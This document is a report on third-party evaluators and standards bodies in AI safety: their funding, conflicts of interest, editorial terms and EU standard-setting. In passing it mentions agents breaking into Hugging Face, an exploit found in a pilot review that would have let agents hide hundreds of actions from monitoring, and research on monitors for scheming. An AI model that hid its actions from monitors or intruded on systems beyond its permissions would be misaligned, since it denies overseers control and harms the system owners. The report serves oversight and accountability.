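# Neutral intermediaries in AI safety: standards, evaluation, incident sharing and independence from funders

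## What is a neutral intermediary, and what does independence require?

Intermediaries in AI safety are bodies that carry information, judgements or agreements between AI developers and the people who rely on or oversee those developers. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions on 5 November, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers outside the company therefore have little means of checking the conclusions and have to rely on METR's word.

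Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. METR is a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety practices. Other intermediaries write safety standards or collect reports of things that went wrong. Redaction is the removal of confidential or dangerous details from a report before publication.

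### Why intermediaries arise

Developers will not publish some of the information that outsiders need. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it withholds some material because it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, because it is commercially sensitive. It proposes showing the material to evaluators, who would share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else.

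Competition between AI companies adds a second difficulty. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's November report were meant to keep out information that could speed up other developers. AI companies also worry that evaluators working inside their organizations could take proprietary information to competitors, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026).

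Expertise is also scarce. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and few people both know how to draw out a model's hidden capabilities and have deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. The Forum represents the companies being assessed, and it presents outside assessment as a complement to internal work, for use "where appropriate". The scarcity it describes still matters for independence, because all sides need the same few experts.

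### Brokerage between unconnected groups

Sociologists call a person who connects otherwise separate groups a broker. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt (2004) observed that opinion and behaviour vary less within groups than between them. People attend to their own group, which leaves gaps in the flow of information between groups that Burt called structural holes. A broker whose contacts span a hole gets information earlier, gets a wider range of it, and learns to translate between groups.

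Burt tested the idea on managers in a large American electronics company. Higher pay, good evaluations, promotions and ideas that senior colleagues valued went disproportionately to managers whose networks spanned structural holes. He described four levels at which such a person can create value:

- telling each group about the other's interests and difficulties;
- carrying a good practice from one group to the other;
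- seeing that the experience of an apparently unrelated group applies by analogy;
- combining beliefs or practices from both groups into something new.

METR has tested models for both Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep their methods from each other, so it bridges a structural hole between them. It could carry a safety practice from one company to the other, which is Burt's second level of brokerage, if its confidentiality terms allowed.

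Burt's theory explains why a broker gains from its position but leaves open whether the groups on either side gain too. He listed organised crime, fraud and the corporate failures at Enron and WorldCom among the cases where brokers have benefited. Golub, Stovel and Meyersson Milgrom (2011), in *Stabilizing brokerage*, reviewed sociological and economic models and argued that brokerage is also fragile.

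Gould and Fernandez (1989) showed in *Structures of Mediation* that a broker can have five roles, depending on which groups the broker and the two parties belong to. A coordinator shares a group with both parties, as the Frontier Model Forum does when it passes one member's practice to another. A consultant is an outsider who connects two members of the same group, such as an evaluator who carries a testing method between two developers. A gatekeeper belongs to the receiving group and controls what comes in, like a developer's security team that receives an outsider's findings. A representative carries information out of its own group, as a developer's staff do when they decide what the public may read. A liaison connects two different groups and belongs to neither, as METR does between Anthropic and the public.

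One organisation can hold several of these roles at once, and each carries different risks. The fear is that METR might leak secrets as a consultant between rivals, or soften its findings as a liaison to the public. The William T. Grant Foundation has suggested that gatekeepers are well placed to filter information because they already speak the recipients' language, while liaisons may find it easiest to synthesise information. A liaison has to learn the language of both sides, and in AI it can learn the developer's language only if the developer cooperates.

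### Organisations that answer to two sides

The political scientist David Guston developed the idea of a boundary organisation, an institution that straddles the boundary between science and politics. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) sets out three criteria. The organisation gives both sides an opportunity to make and use "boundary objects", which each side can use for its own purposes (a scientist uses a patent to establish priority, while a politician counts patents to measure productivity). It involves people from both sides, usually along with professional mediators. It also has a distinct line of accountability to each side.

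The last criterion draws on principal-agent theory, which treats organisations as relationships in which a principal delegates work to an agent who may hide information or behaviour. A boundary organisation is an agent with two principals. If it favours one, it risks losing the other, and Guston attributed its stability to this pressure from both sides.

His example was the Office of Technology Assessment, which analysed technical questions for the US Congress. It answered to both Democrats and Republicans, who sat on its governing board and read its work, so it had a reason to produce analyses that either party could use. This accountability to both parties had protected its reputation, but Congress still abolished it in 1995, mainly to save money.

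The workshop's example most obviously relevant to AI is the Health Effects Institute, which funds and reviews research on air pollution from vehicles. It was created when the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry did not trust each other's science. Each contributed about half of its budget of roughly $6 million. The sponsors approved appointments to the board, which then acted independently. One committee chose and oversaw the research, and another reviewed the results and published its critique alongside them. When the National Academy of Sciences examined the institute in 1993, it praised the quality of the research but found it lacking in relevance and timeliness, and recommended relaxing the insistence on balanced funding. The workshop used its cases to check whether the concept of boundary organisations was plausible, but did not test whether they work better than alternatives.

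A partial AI counterpart is the pilot review that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, carried out at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They gave the company a 61-page report and the public a broad summary, so each audience received something it could use. The resemblance does not extend to accountability, because OpenAI could redact the summary and decline to invite the evaluators back, while the public had no comparable power over them.

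### Regulator, intermediary, target

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party to political scientists' usual model of regulation, which has only a rule-maker and a rule-taker. A regulator (R) works through an intermediary (I) to change the behaviour of a target (T). The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, has too few inspectors of its own, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors of food imports. Regulators turn to intermediaries for operational capacity (including access to the target), expertise, independence, and legitimacy in the eyes of those affected.

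A law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 fits the model closely. The state (R) will require large frontier developers (T) to have independent third parties (I) audit them every year from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). California's law of September 2026 fits it only partly. It lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against stated criteria, but does not require developers to use one.

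The model is most useful on capture, in which a body that oversees or mediates gradually comes to favour the interests of those it oversees or serves. With three parties, capture can run in several directions. The target may dominate the regulator directly or through the intermediary. An intermediary may steer the regulator towards rules that create demand for its own services. A regulator may dominate an intermediary, perhaps to appear to be taking action. Abbott and colleagues also warn of "intermediary shopping", in which a target that pays for its own assessment threatens to switch to another intermediary. Professional reputation, accreditation and compulsory rotation can reduce that risk.

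In AI, the regulator has so far been mostly absent from the chain. According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results. Several of these authors belong to organisations that want a larger role for independent evaluation, but the published terms of recent reviews support much of their description. AI evaluators are therefore in a position that is weak under the theory, in which an intermediary is formally independent but relies on its target for resources or appointment. In a follow-up article, *Enriching the RIT Framework* (2017), Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal accordingly stressed how intermediaries are selected and by whom.

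### What intermediaries pass between the parties

Neutral intermediaries mostly handle standards, evaluations and information about incidents. A standard is an agreed written statement of what a system or an organisation must do, or of how to test it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as an empirical assessment of AI models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. Methods include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did so, or acted outside its authorised limits.

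The pilot at OpenAI helps to distinguish evaluation findings from incidents. METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. This was an evaluation finding, and an incident would have occurred only if an agent had used the exploit. Standards affect both. The Frontier Model Forum notes that without technical standards for frontier evaluations, assessors design their studies differently and readers struggle to compare the results.

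| Role | What it passes between the parties | How a partial one could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Information or requests that the sides would not exchange directly | By holding back or colouring what it passes on |
| Facilitator | Invitations, agendas and draft agreements, while the parties supply the substance | By choosing who attends and what they discuss |
| Standard-setter | Written criteria that apply to many developers | By writing criteria that favoured companies already meet |
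| Evaluator | A judgement on a particular model or practice, with evidence | By avoiding hard tests or softening conclusions |
| Incident clearing house | Reports of events and the lessons from them | By filtering which events other parties hear about |

Whether a third party is a broker or a facilitator depends more on what it does than on its position. *Brokerage as a process* (Obstfeld, Borgatti and Davis, 2014) separates the pattern of connections around a third party from the third party's behavior, and names three orientations. A conduit passes things along. The *tertius gaudens*, "the third who rejoices", profits from keeping the parties apart, and the *tertius iungens*, "the third who joins", brings them together. A facilitator is a *tertius iungens*, and the parties may stop needing it if it succeeds.

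### Neutrality and independence

An intermediary is neutral if it has no stake in which side benefits or in what it finds. It is independent if it can choose its questions and methods, reach conclusions and publish them without the party it assesses or its funder being able to prevent or punish it. A campaign group that wants frontier development to stop, and takes nothing from developers, may be fully independent without being neutral. The Office of Technology Assessment had a reputation for neutrality but lacked independence, because its only client could close it. Independence is easier to write rules about because powers to pay, admit or veto are often set out in contracts, which outsiders can examine if the parties disclose them, whereas interests are hard to observe.

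It comes in at least four kinds, and an organisation can have one while lacking another.

*Financial independence* concerns where an assessor's money comes from. Under an issuer-pays arrangement, the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. A pooled fund removes this direct link by having many companies pay an administrator they do not control, which then pays the assessors. METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

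*Operational independence* concerns access to models, computing and data, and METR's position is weaker here. AI companies give it access and tokens (the units in which they meter use of their models). METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. No money changes hands, but a developer could withdraw something METR needs. Adan and colleagues, who studied African and international evaluation projects, say independent evaluation requires the ability to run and repeat tests and the continuity to keep assessing over time, as well as freedom of judgement. They also cite researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even when nobody censors them.

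Editorial control is the power to approve, change or block what an evaluator publishes, and *editorial independence* is freedom from that control. Anthropic has set up three tiers of evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results, but evaluators in the middle tier do not. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR's November report came out of an earlier, separate project in which Anthropic could redact anything non-public, so the two organisations have worked under very different editorial terms within a few months.

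*Personal independence* concerns evaluators' own shares, careers and friendships. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess. This rule had some practical importance in November 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Careers and friendships are harder to police, especially for an embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the developer with access to its internal systems and employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) reported that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware and office space. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The evaluators can probably learn things this way that they could not learn from documents. But they may also have to publish criticism of people they see every day, and the field is small enough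 that Anthropic could be their next employer. A waiting period before evaluators may join a company they have assessed would address the conflict over future jobs, but not the one over friendships.

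## Who are the intermediaries in AI safety, and who pays them?

Most of the organisations that assess frontier developers are small and less than four years old. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman put their number at a few dozen worldwide. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed verifiers. The money comes from donors, customers, investors, member companies or taxpayers, and several organisations draw on more than one source.

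### How the field grew

The Partnership on AI is the oldest of the main bodies. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016. It brings companies together with researchers and campaigners to discuss good practice, so it is a facilitator rather than an evaluator. Half the members of its first full board came from companies and half from outside them.

Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership in October 2020. It said in its resignation letter that civil society had a shrinking role there, and that the Partnership had not led its member companies to consult civil society groups systematically. This was one member's judgement, and it was more about the Partnership's influence on companies than about any bias in its work. Still, it points to a weakness of mixed membership. A campaign group can argue and vote, but its strongest sanction is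 to leave, and the companies can carry on without it.

In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. The team responsible left ARC that December and became METR. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) described ARC's work for Anthropic as an audit that the company had commissioned. METR later described the work more modestly, saying it had piloted "informal" procedures with the companies but had no formal arrangements for testing their models. It said the companies had given it computing credits and some non-public access. Apollo Research, another evaluator, announced its formation in May 2023. It specialises in scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against its developer's intentions.

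Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes that November. In 2025, the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Growth was much faster in 2026. In January Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, an institute that develops methods for auditing frontier developers. AVERI endorsed the Illinois audit law, which will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help explain what had happened. In September Anthropic's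 chief executive promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive endorsed the idea.

CNBC (2026) reported in October that these organisations had been a fairly quiet part of the industry only two months earlier. METR, one of the most prominent, still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needed "a viable business model".

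### Member companies

The Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons get most of their funding from members. MLCommons is an industry consortium that began by benchmarking the speed of AI hardware and software and later added safety benchmarks. Its members include companies whose products it measures. The Forum more clearly represents one side, because frontier developers fund and govern it.

The Forum also funds outside researchers through the AI Safety Fund, which its founding companies and several philanthropic donors launched in October 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported that 11 grantees had received more than $5 million between them. The Fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. One grantee was Apollo Research, whose project was to build "black box" monitors, which look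 for signs of scheming in an agent's visible behaviour without examining the model's internal workings.

Apollo therefore received money that came partly from developers whose models it tests. The pressure on Apollo was probably weaker than a direct grant would have created, because no single developer made the award and it paid for research rather than a verdict on a particular model. But the Fund is less independent of the companies than a true pooled fund would be, because the companies govern the association that announces the awards.

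Both companies and philanthropic donors fund the Partnership on AI. This gives it some protection if any one funder leaves, but its work requires the companies to keep participating.

### Donors

METR has the strictest published rule against company money. It refuses funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also receives some public money. The UK AI Security Institute is a listed supporter, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

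METR's income has risen steeply. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, while its total contributions for 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. The growth still seems to have exceeded METR's plans. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026.

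A long list of donors protects an evaluator if none of them is indispensable. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures and forecasts AI progress, shows how hard that is. It publishes every donation of $70,000 or more, and Epoch AI's *Funders* records $22.7 million in October 2026 from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, which had also given $8.5 million in April 2025. Readers can therefore see this concentration, but Epoch would still have to replace a great deal of money if Coefficient Giving withdrew.

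Transluce, also a nonprofit, researches and evaluates AI systems. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted a standard called AEF-1, under which they answer questions about the conditions of an evaluation and their conflicts of interest.

### Customers and investors

AI auditors have disagreed about fees since the field began. In 2023, researchers and auditing executives founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. According to Semafor, one of its most important principles was that auditors should answer only to the public or a regulator and have no financial ties to the companies they examine.

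Apollo Research takes a different view in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), arguing that evaluation should be modelled on larger, established industries and that evaluators deserve fair compensation. Until better mechanisms exist, it generally asks the parties it works for to pay the market rate. It refuses work in which the fee depends on the outcome, and it excludes from an evaluation any employee with a financial interest in the organisation concerned. It also refuses other grants and investments from organisations whose models it evaluates. The AI Safety Fund grant may comply with the letter of that last rule, since it came through a fund and not from a developer, but it is harder to reconcile with the rule's purpose.

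Apollo's norms would stop a developer from paying extra for a good result. They do less to address the risk that an evaluator who disappoints a developer will lose future work. Venkatasubramanian described this fear to CNBC as an auditor asking "Is my business going to dry up?" after an unfavourable report.

Since January 2026 Apollo has also had investors. It left the charity that had housed it and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its research and evaluations was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round, while philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research. The company has kept growing, and *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026)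 announced an office in Washington, citing increased interest from the US government.

Apollo's investors are paying for a product arm, which began with tools for monitoring AI agents that write code. Apollo is giving priority to customers at the frontier of developing or using agents, so some could be companies whose models it also evaluates. Selling these tools could lead Apollo to go easy on a company that buys them, or to stress the dangers they address.

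To protect its mission, Apollo has reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. When Apollo announced this, the board had three seats, including only one of the reserved ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took that seat and has one of the board's three votes. He later told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators, and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

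Vals AI is a more conventional startup. It builds benchmarks that measure how well models do professional work such as legal research, and according to CNBC it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026. In August it raised $40 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The company says its revenue has grown eightfold compared with the whole of 2025, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. Vals AI argues that finance and healthcare have independent institutions to measure quality, whereas AI companies often produce or run the benchmarks for their own models. This is a good argument for having a separate evaluator, but it leaves open whether that evaluator should be a company whose investors expect a return.

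Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, has the most direct financial link to a developer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty's staff would work inside the company to test its safeguards and assess whether its models act in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this work. It said that the work was urgent and no settled system for funding independent evaluation existed, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

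Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate business relationship. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest. Anthropic has been open about the fee, but the fee is only part of Accenture's interest. A harsh assessment by Faculty could jeopardize both Faculty's contract and the sales that another part of Accenture hopes to make.

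### Taxpayers

The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Both depend on governments rather than on developers' fees, and those governments can change the two bodies' purpose. In a mild example, both governments dropped the word "safety" from the bodies' names in 2025. Ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country may also want to avoid a quarrel with them.

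The table compares the main bodies.

| Body | Who pays | Who governs it | What affects its independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | It represents the developers that others assess |
| MLCommons | Members, including AI and chip companies | A board drawn largely from members | It measures some members' products |
| Partnership on AI | Companies and philanthropic donors | A board with corporate and non-profit members | It needs companies to keep taking part |
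| METR | Donors, who committed about $71 million in six months of 2026 | Its own nonprofit board | It refuses company money but uses free tokens |
| Apollo Research | Customers, investors and some philanthropic donors | A board of three in January 2026, one of them a mission director | It bars fees that depend on results but may sell tools to companies it evaluates |
| Vals AI | Customers and investors, who put in $40 million in August 2026 | Its directors, as a private company | Its investors expect a return |
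| Faculty | Anthropic, for its embedded evaluators | Accenture | Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers, mainly | A government department | Ministers can change its remit |
| CAISI | American taxpayers | The Department of Commerce | A new administration can change its remit |

### Support other than cash

Evaluators use many tokens when they run an AI agent repeatedly on long tasks. Developers can provide these tokens free or give evaluators compute credits. They can also give evaluators access to unreleased models. METR names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens.

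METR calls the free tokens it receives "significant". In a disclosure that NPR quoted, it said that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

Donors can replace some of this support. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing, which let Epoch buy capacity instead of asking developers for it. METR could presumably use part of its $71 million to buy tokens at the public price. But donors can't buy evaluators access to unreleased models, because only the developer has them.

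Developers and evaluators sometimes also share workspace and have personal ties. METR disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Under its recent conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias, and it has promised to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. A stricter rule might leave it short of qualified people. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have met during their careers.

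### Donors and investors with stakes in developers

METR's published ban on donations covers employees of frontier developers but does not mention shareholders. Some of the largest donors to AI safety were early investors in Anthropic. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR thanks both organisations for their support. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is one of the two main funders of Coefficient Giving.

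The 2021 announcement does not show what these investors hold now. If they have kept their shares, they could lose money when an evaluator's findings delay a release or frighten customers. This conflict is weaker than Faculty's, because a foundation that gives METR general support does not hire it to assess a particular model. These donors have also funded organisations that publish unwelcome findings about AI companies, which suggests they care about more than the share price. The more realistic worry is that donors and developers belong to the same social and professional circles and may share assumptions about which risks matter.

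This overlap may grow. Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public could be the largest ever, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Early investors and staff could then more easily sell their own shares and donate the proceeds. METR would have to refuse gifts from current Anthropic employees, but its published wording does not appear to exclude former employees.

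Investors in for-profit evaluators can have similar stakes. Andreessen Horowitz, the lead investor in Vals AI, argued in *Investing in Vals* that "every market eventually needs an independent scorekeeper", but it also owns shares in OpenAI, one of the companies Vals scores. Sequoia Capital has bought shares in both companies too, and Sacra's *Vals AI* lists it among the backers of Vals's $5 million seed round in 2024. Vals has a commercial reason to resist any pressure that might result, since businesses that use its rankings to choose a model would have little use for rankings they distrusted. But those customers would need to know about the shared investors to look for bias.

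### When an evaluator's owner changes

An intermediary can also lose its independence if a developer or one of its suppliers buys it. The Next Web reported that Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the platform open. Nvidia sells the chips that many frontier developers use to train their models, and its executives signed the same White House safety accord as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hugging Face would be an attractive evaluator because it already hosts many models and benchmarks, but if it assessed Anthropic or OpenAI, its parent company would be making money from the growth of the company under review.

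Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, came close to a more direct conflict of interest. In November 2026, OpenAI named it one of four independent assessors that would work inside the company, along with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

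That refusal kept OpenAI from owning Goodfire, but Goodfire may still hope for a better offer and so have reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The work also differs from an ordinary outside assessment because, according to OpenAI, the findings are mainly for its own researchers to use in improving safety, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the project goes on. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. The project may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire's role in it is probably closer to that of a specialist supplier than an independent check on OpenAI.

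## How do intermediaries shape AI safety standards?

Evaluators need criteria for judging developers, but there are few that everyone accepts for frontier models. Formal standards committees, experts appointed by the European Commission, the developers' own association and the evaluators themselves have all been writing rules or guidance for AI. The writers have some influence over what counts as safe enough, so it matters who they are, who can block a draft and who pays for the work.

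### From a proposal to a published standard

Formal standards come from committees whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain. The international committee for AI is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. Its European counterpart is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. National bodies send experts to both committees and vote on the finished text.

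At SC 42, members propose new standards and vote on whether to start work. A European standard that supports a law starts with a request from the European Commission. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission amended the request in 2025, after the EU passed its AI Act.

To take part, a company or campaign group usually joins a national body, pays the membership fee and asks for a place in the delegation. Each national body has a "mirror committee", which follows the European work and agrees on the country's position. A multinational can join in every country where it has a branch, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

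Experts then write the text in JTC 21's five working groups, where they represent themselves and their employers rather than their countries. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, said that a draft often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a starting point, and will find the standard easy to meet if most of the policy stays in. An officer in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote standards.

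A finished draft goes to public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any interested party in a member country can comment at this stage without joining the national body. The committee meets to resolve the comments, the national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard.

CEN and CENELEC shortened this procedure in October 2025, when the work was running late. They gave six delayed drafts to a small drafting group. They also decided to skip the formal vote whenever an enquiry ended positively and to deal with the comments in the next version of the standard (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They called the measures exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the enquiry remained open to everyone. But if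 an outsider first comments at the enquiry, their objection may now be addressed only after companies have begun to follow the first edition.

Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, which large companies can afford more easily than small firms and campaign groups. EU law gives four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers, a right to take part in standards work but no vote. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission listed its average annual grants to them. The small-business organisation received €1.65 million, the consumer organisation €1.37 million, the environmental organisation €833,000 and the workers' organisation, ETUC, €366,000. These grants cover standards work in every field, so only part of the money goes to AI.

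### Why European standards carry legal weight

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested to support a law. If the Commission is satisfied with the standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". A company may comply another way, but it must then work out for itself what a word such as "transparency" requires.

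The AI Act uses harmonised standards for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It lets most providers of these systems assess their own compliance, so the standards may be the only detailed outside criteria applied before a system reaches the market.

Private bodies write the text, so the main public check is the Commission's power to refuse citation. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, without drafting or voting. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, structure and level of detail in the technical requirements. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can still formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

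EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard for the AI Act to complete this process. It covers a provider's procedures for controlling how it develops, documents and maintains an AI system. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*) and had published it by the end of July (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

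Other important standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and its cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, went to national bodies for enquiry only in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard is due to be published in January 2027. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development, though many of these do not directly support the Act.

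These delays have already affected the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, cites the late standards as one reason compliance proved more burdensome than expected. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendments moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Counting the participants

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved or whom other participants named, then added a few from other online sources. Of the 143 people it found, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from universities and think tanks and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked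 for American corporations, including four current Microsoft employees.

The list was incomplete. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission said that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, but acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume that some kinds of expert were more likely than others to declare their membership online. This is debatable, because consultants can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while trade union officials have less to gain. The true share of companies and consultancies could therefore be somewhat lower than the list showed.

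A year later, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. The Commission's reply gave neither percentages nor a response rate, and the full results are on a platform that the public cannot use. The same people may also be classified differently in the two counts. For example, Corporate Europe Observatory would group a self-employed consultant with industry, but the same consultant might appear in the questionnaire as an independent.

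The national committees that publish their membership provide better evidence. National committees also matter more, because they decide how each country votes. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry held more than half the places on the French committee and civil society held 4 per cent. In Britain, two of 89 members came from civil society, and in the Netherlands, 30 of 52 came from industry.

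A headcount can understate or overstate influence. One expert with long experience of AI standards described people from seven countries voicing similar opinions in a meeting and said, "you realise they all have the same line manager." But the organisation that represents small businesses convenes the working group on quality and risk management, and ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) also found an imbalance of participation and influence in the committees, and warned that standards could make it harder for start-ups to enter the market. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so the concern also comes from within the industry.

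### A dispute over the meaning of risk

JTC 21 could build on the work of SC 42, which had already written standards on many of the same subjects. Agreements between the European and international bodies favour using international texts where these meet European legal needs. Companies with customers in many countries generally want this too, since they would rather follow one standard than two. But these companies appear to have more influence at SC 42 than at JTC 21. When Corporate Europe Observatory examined SC 42, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. The four organisations with a guaranteed role in European standard-setting have no automatic right to attend SC 42's meetings.

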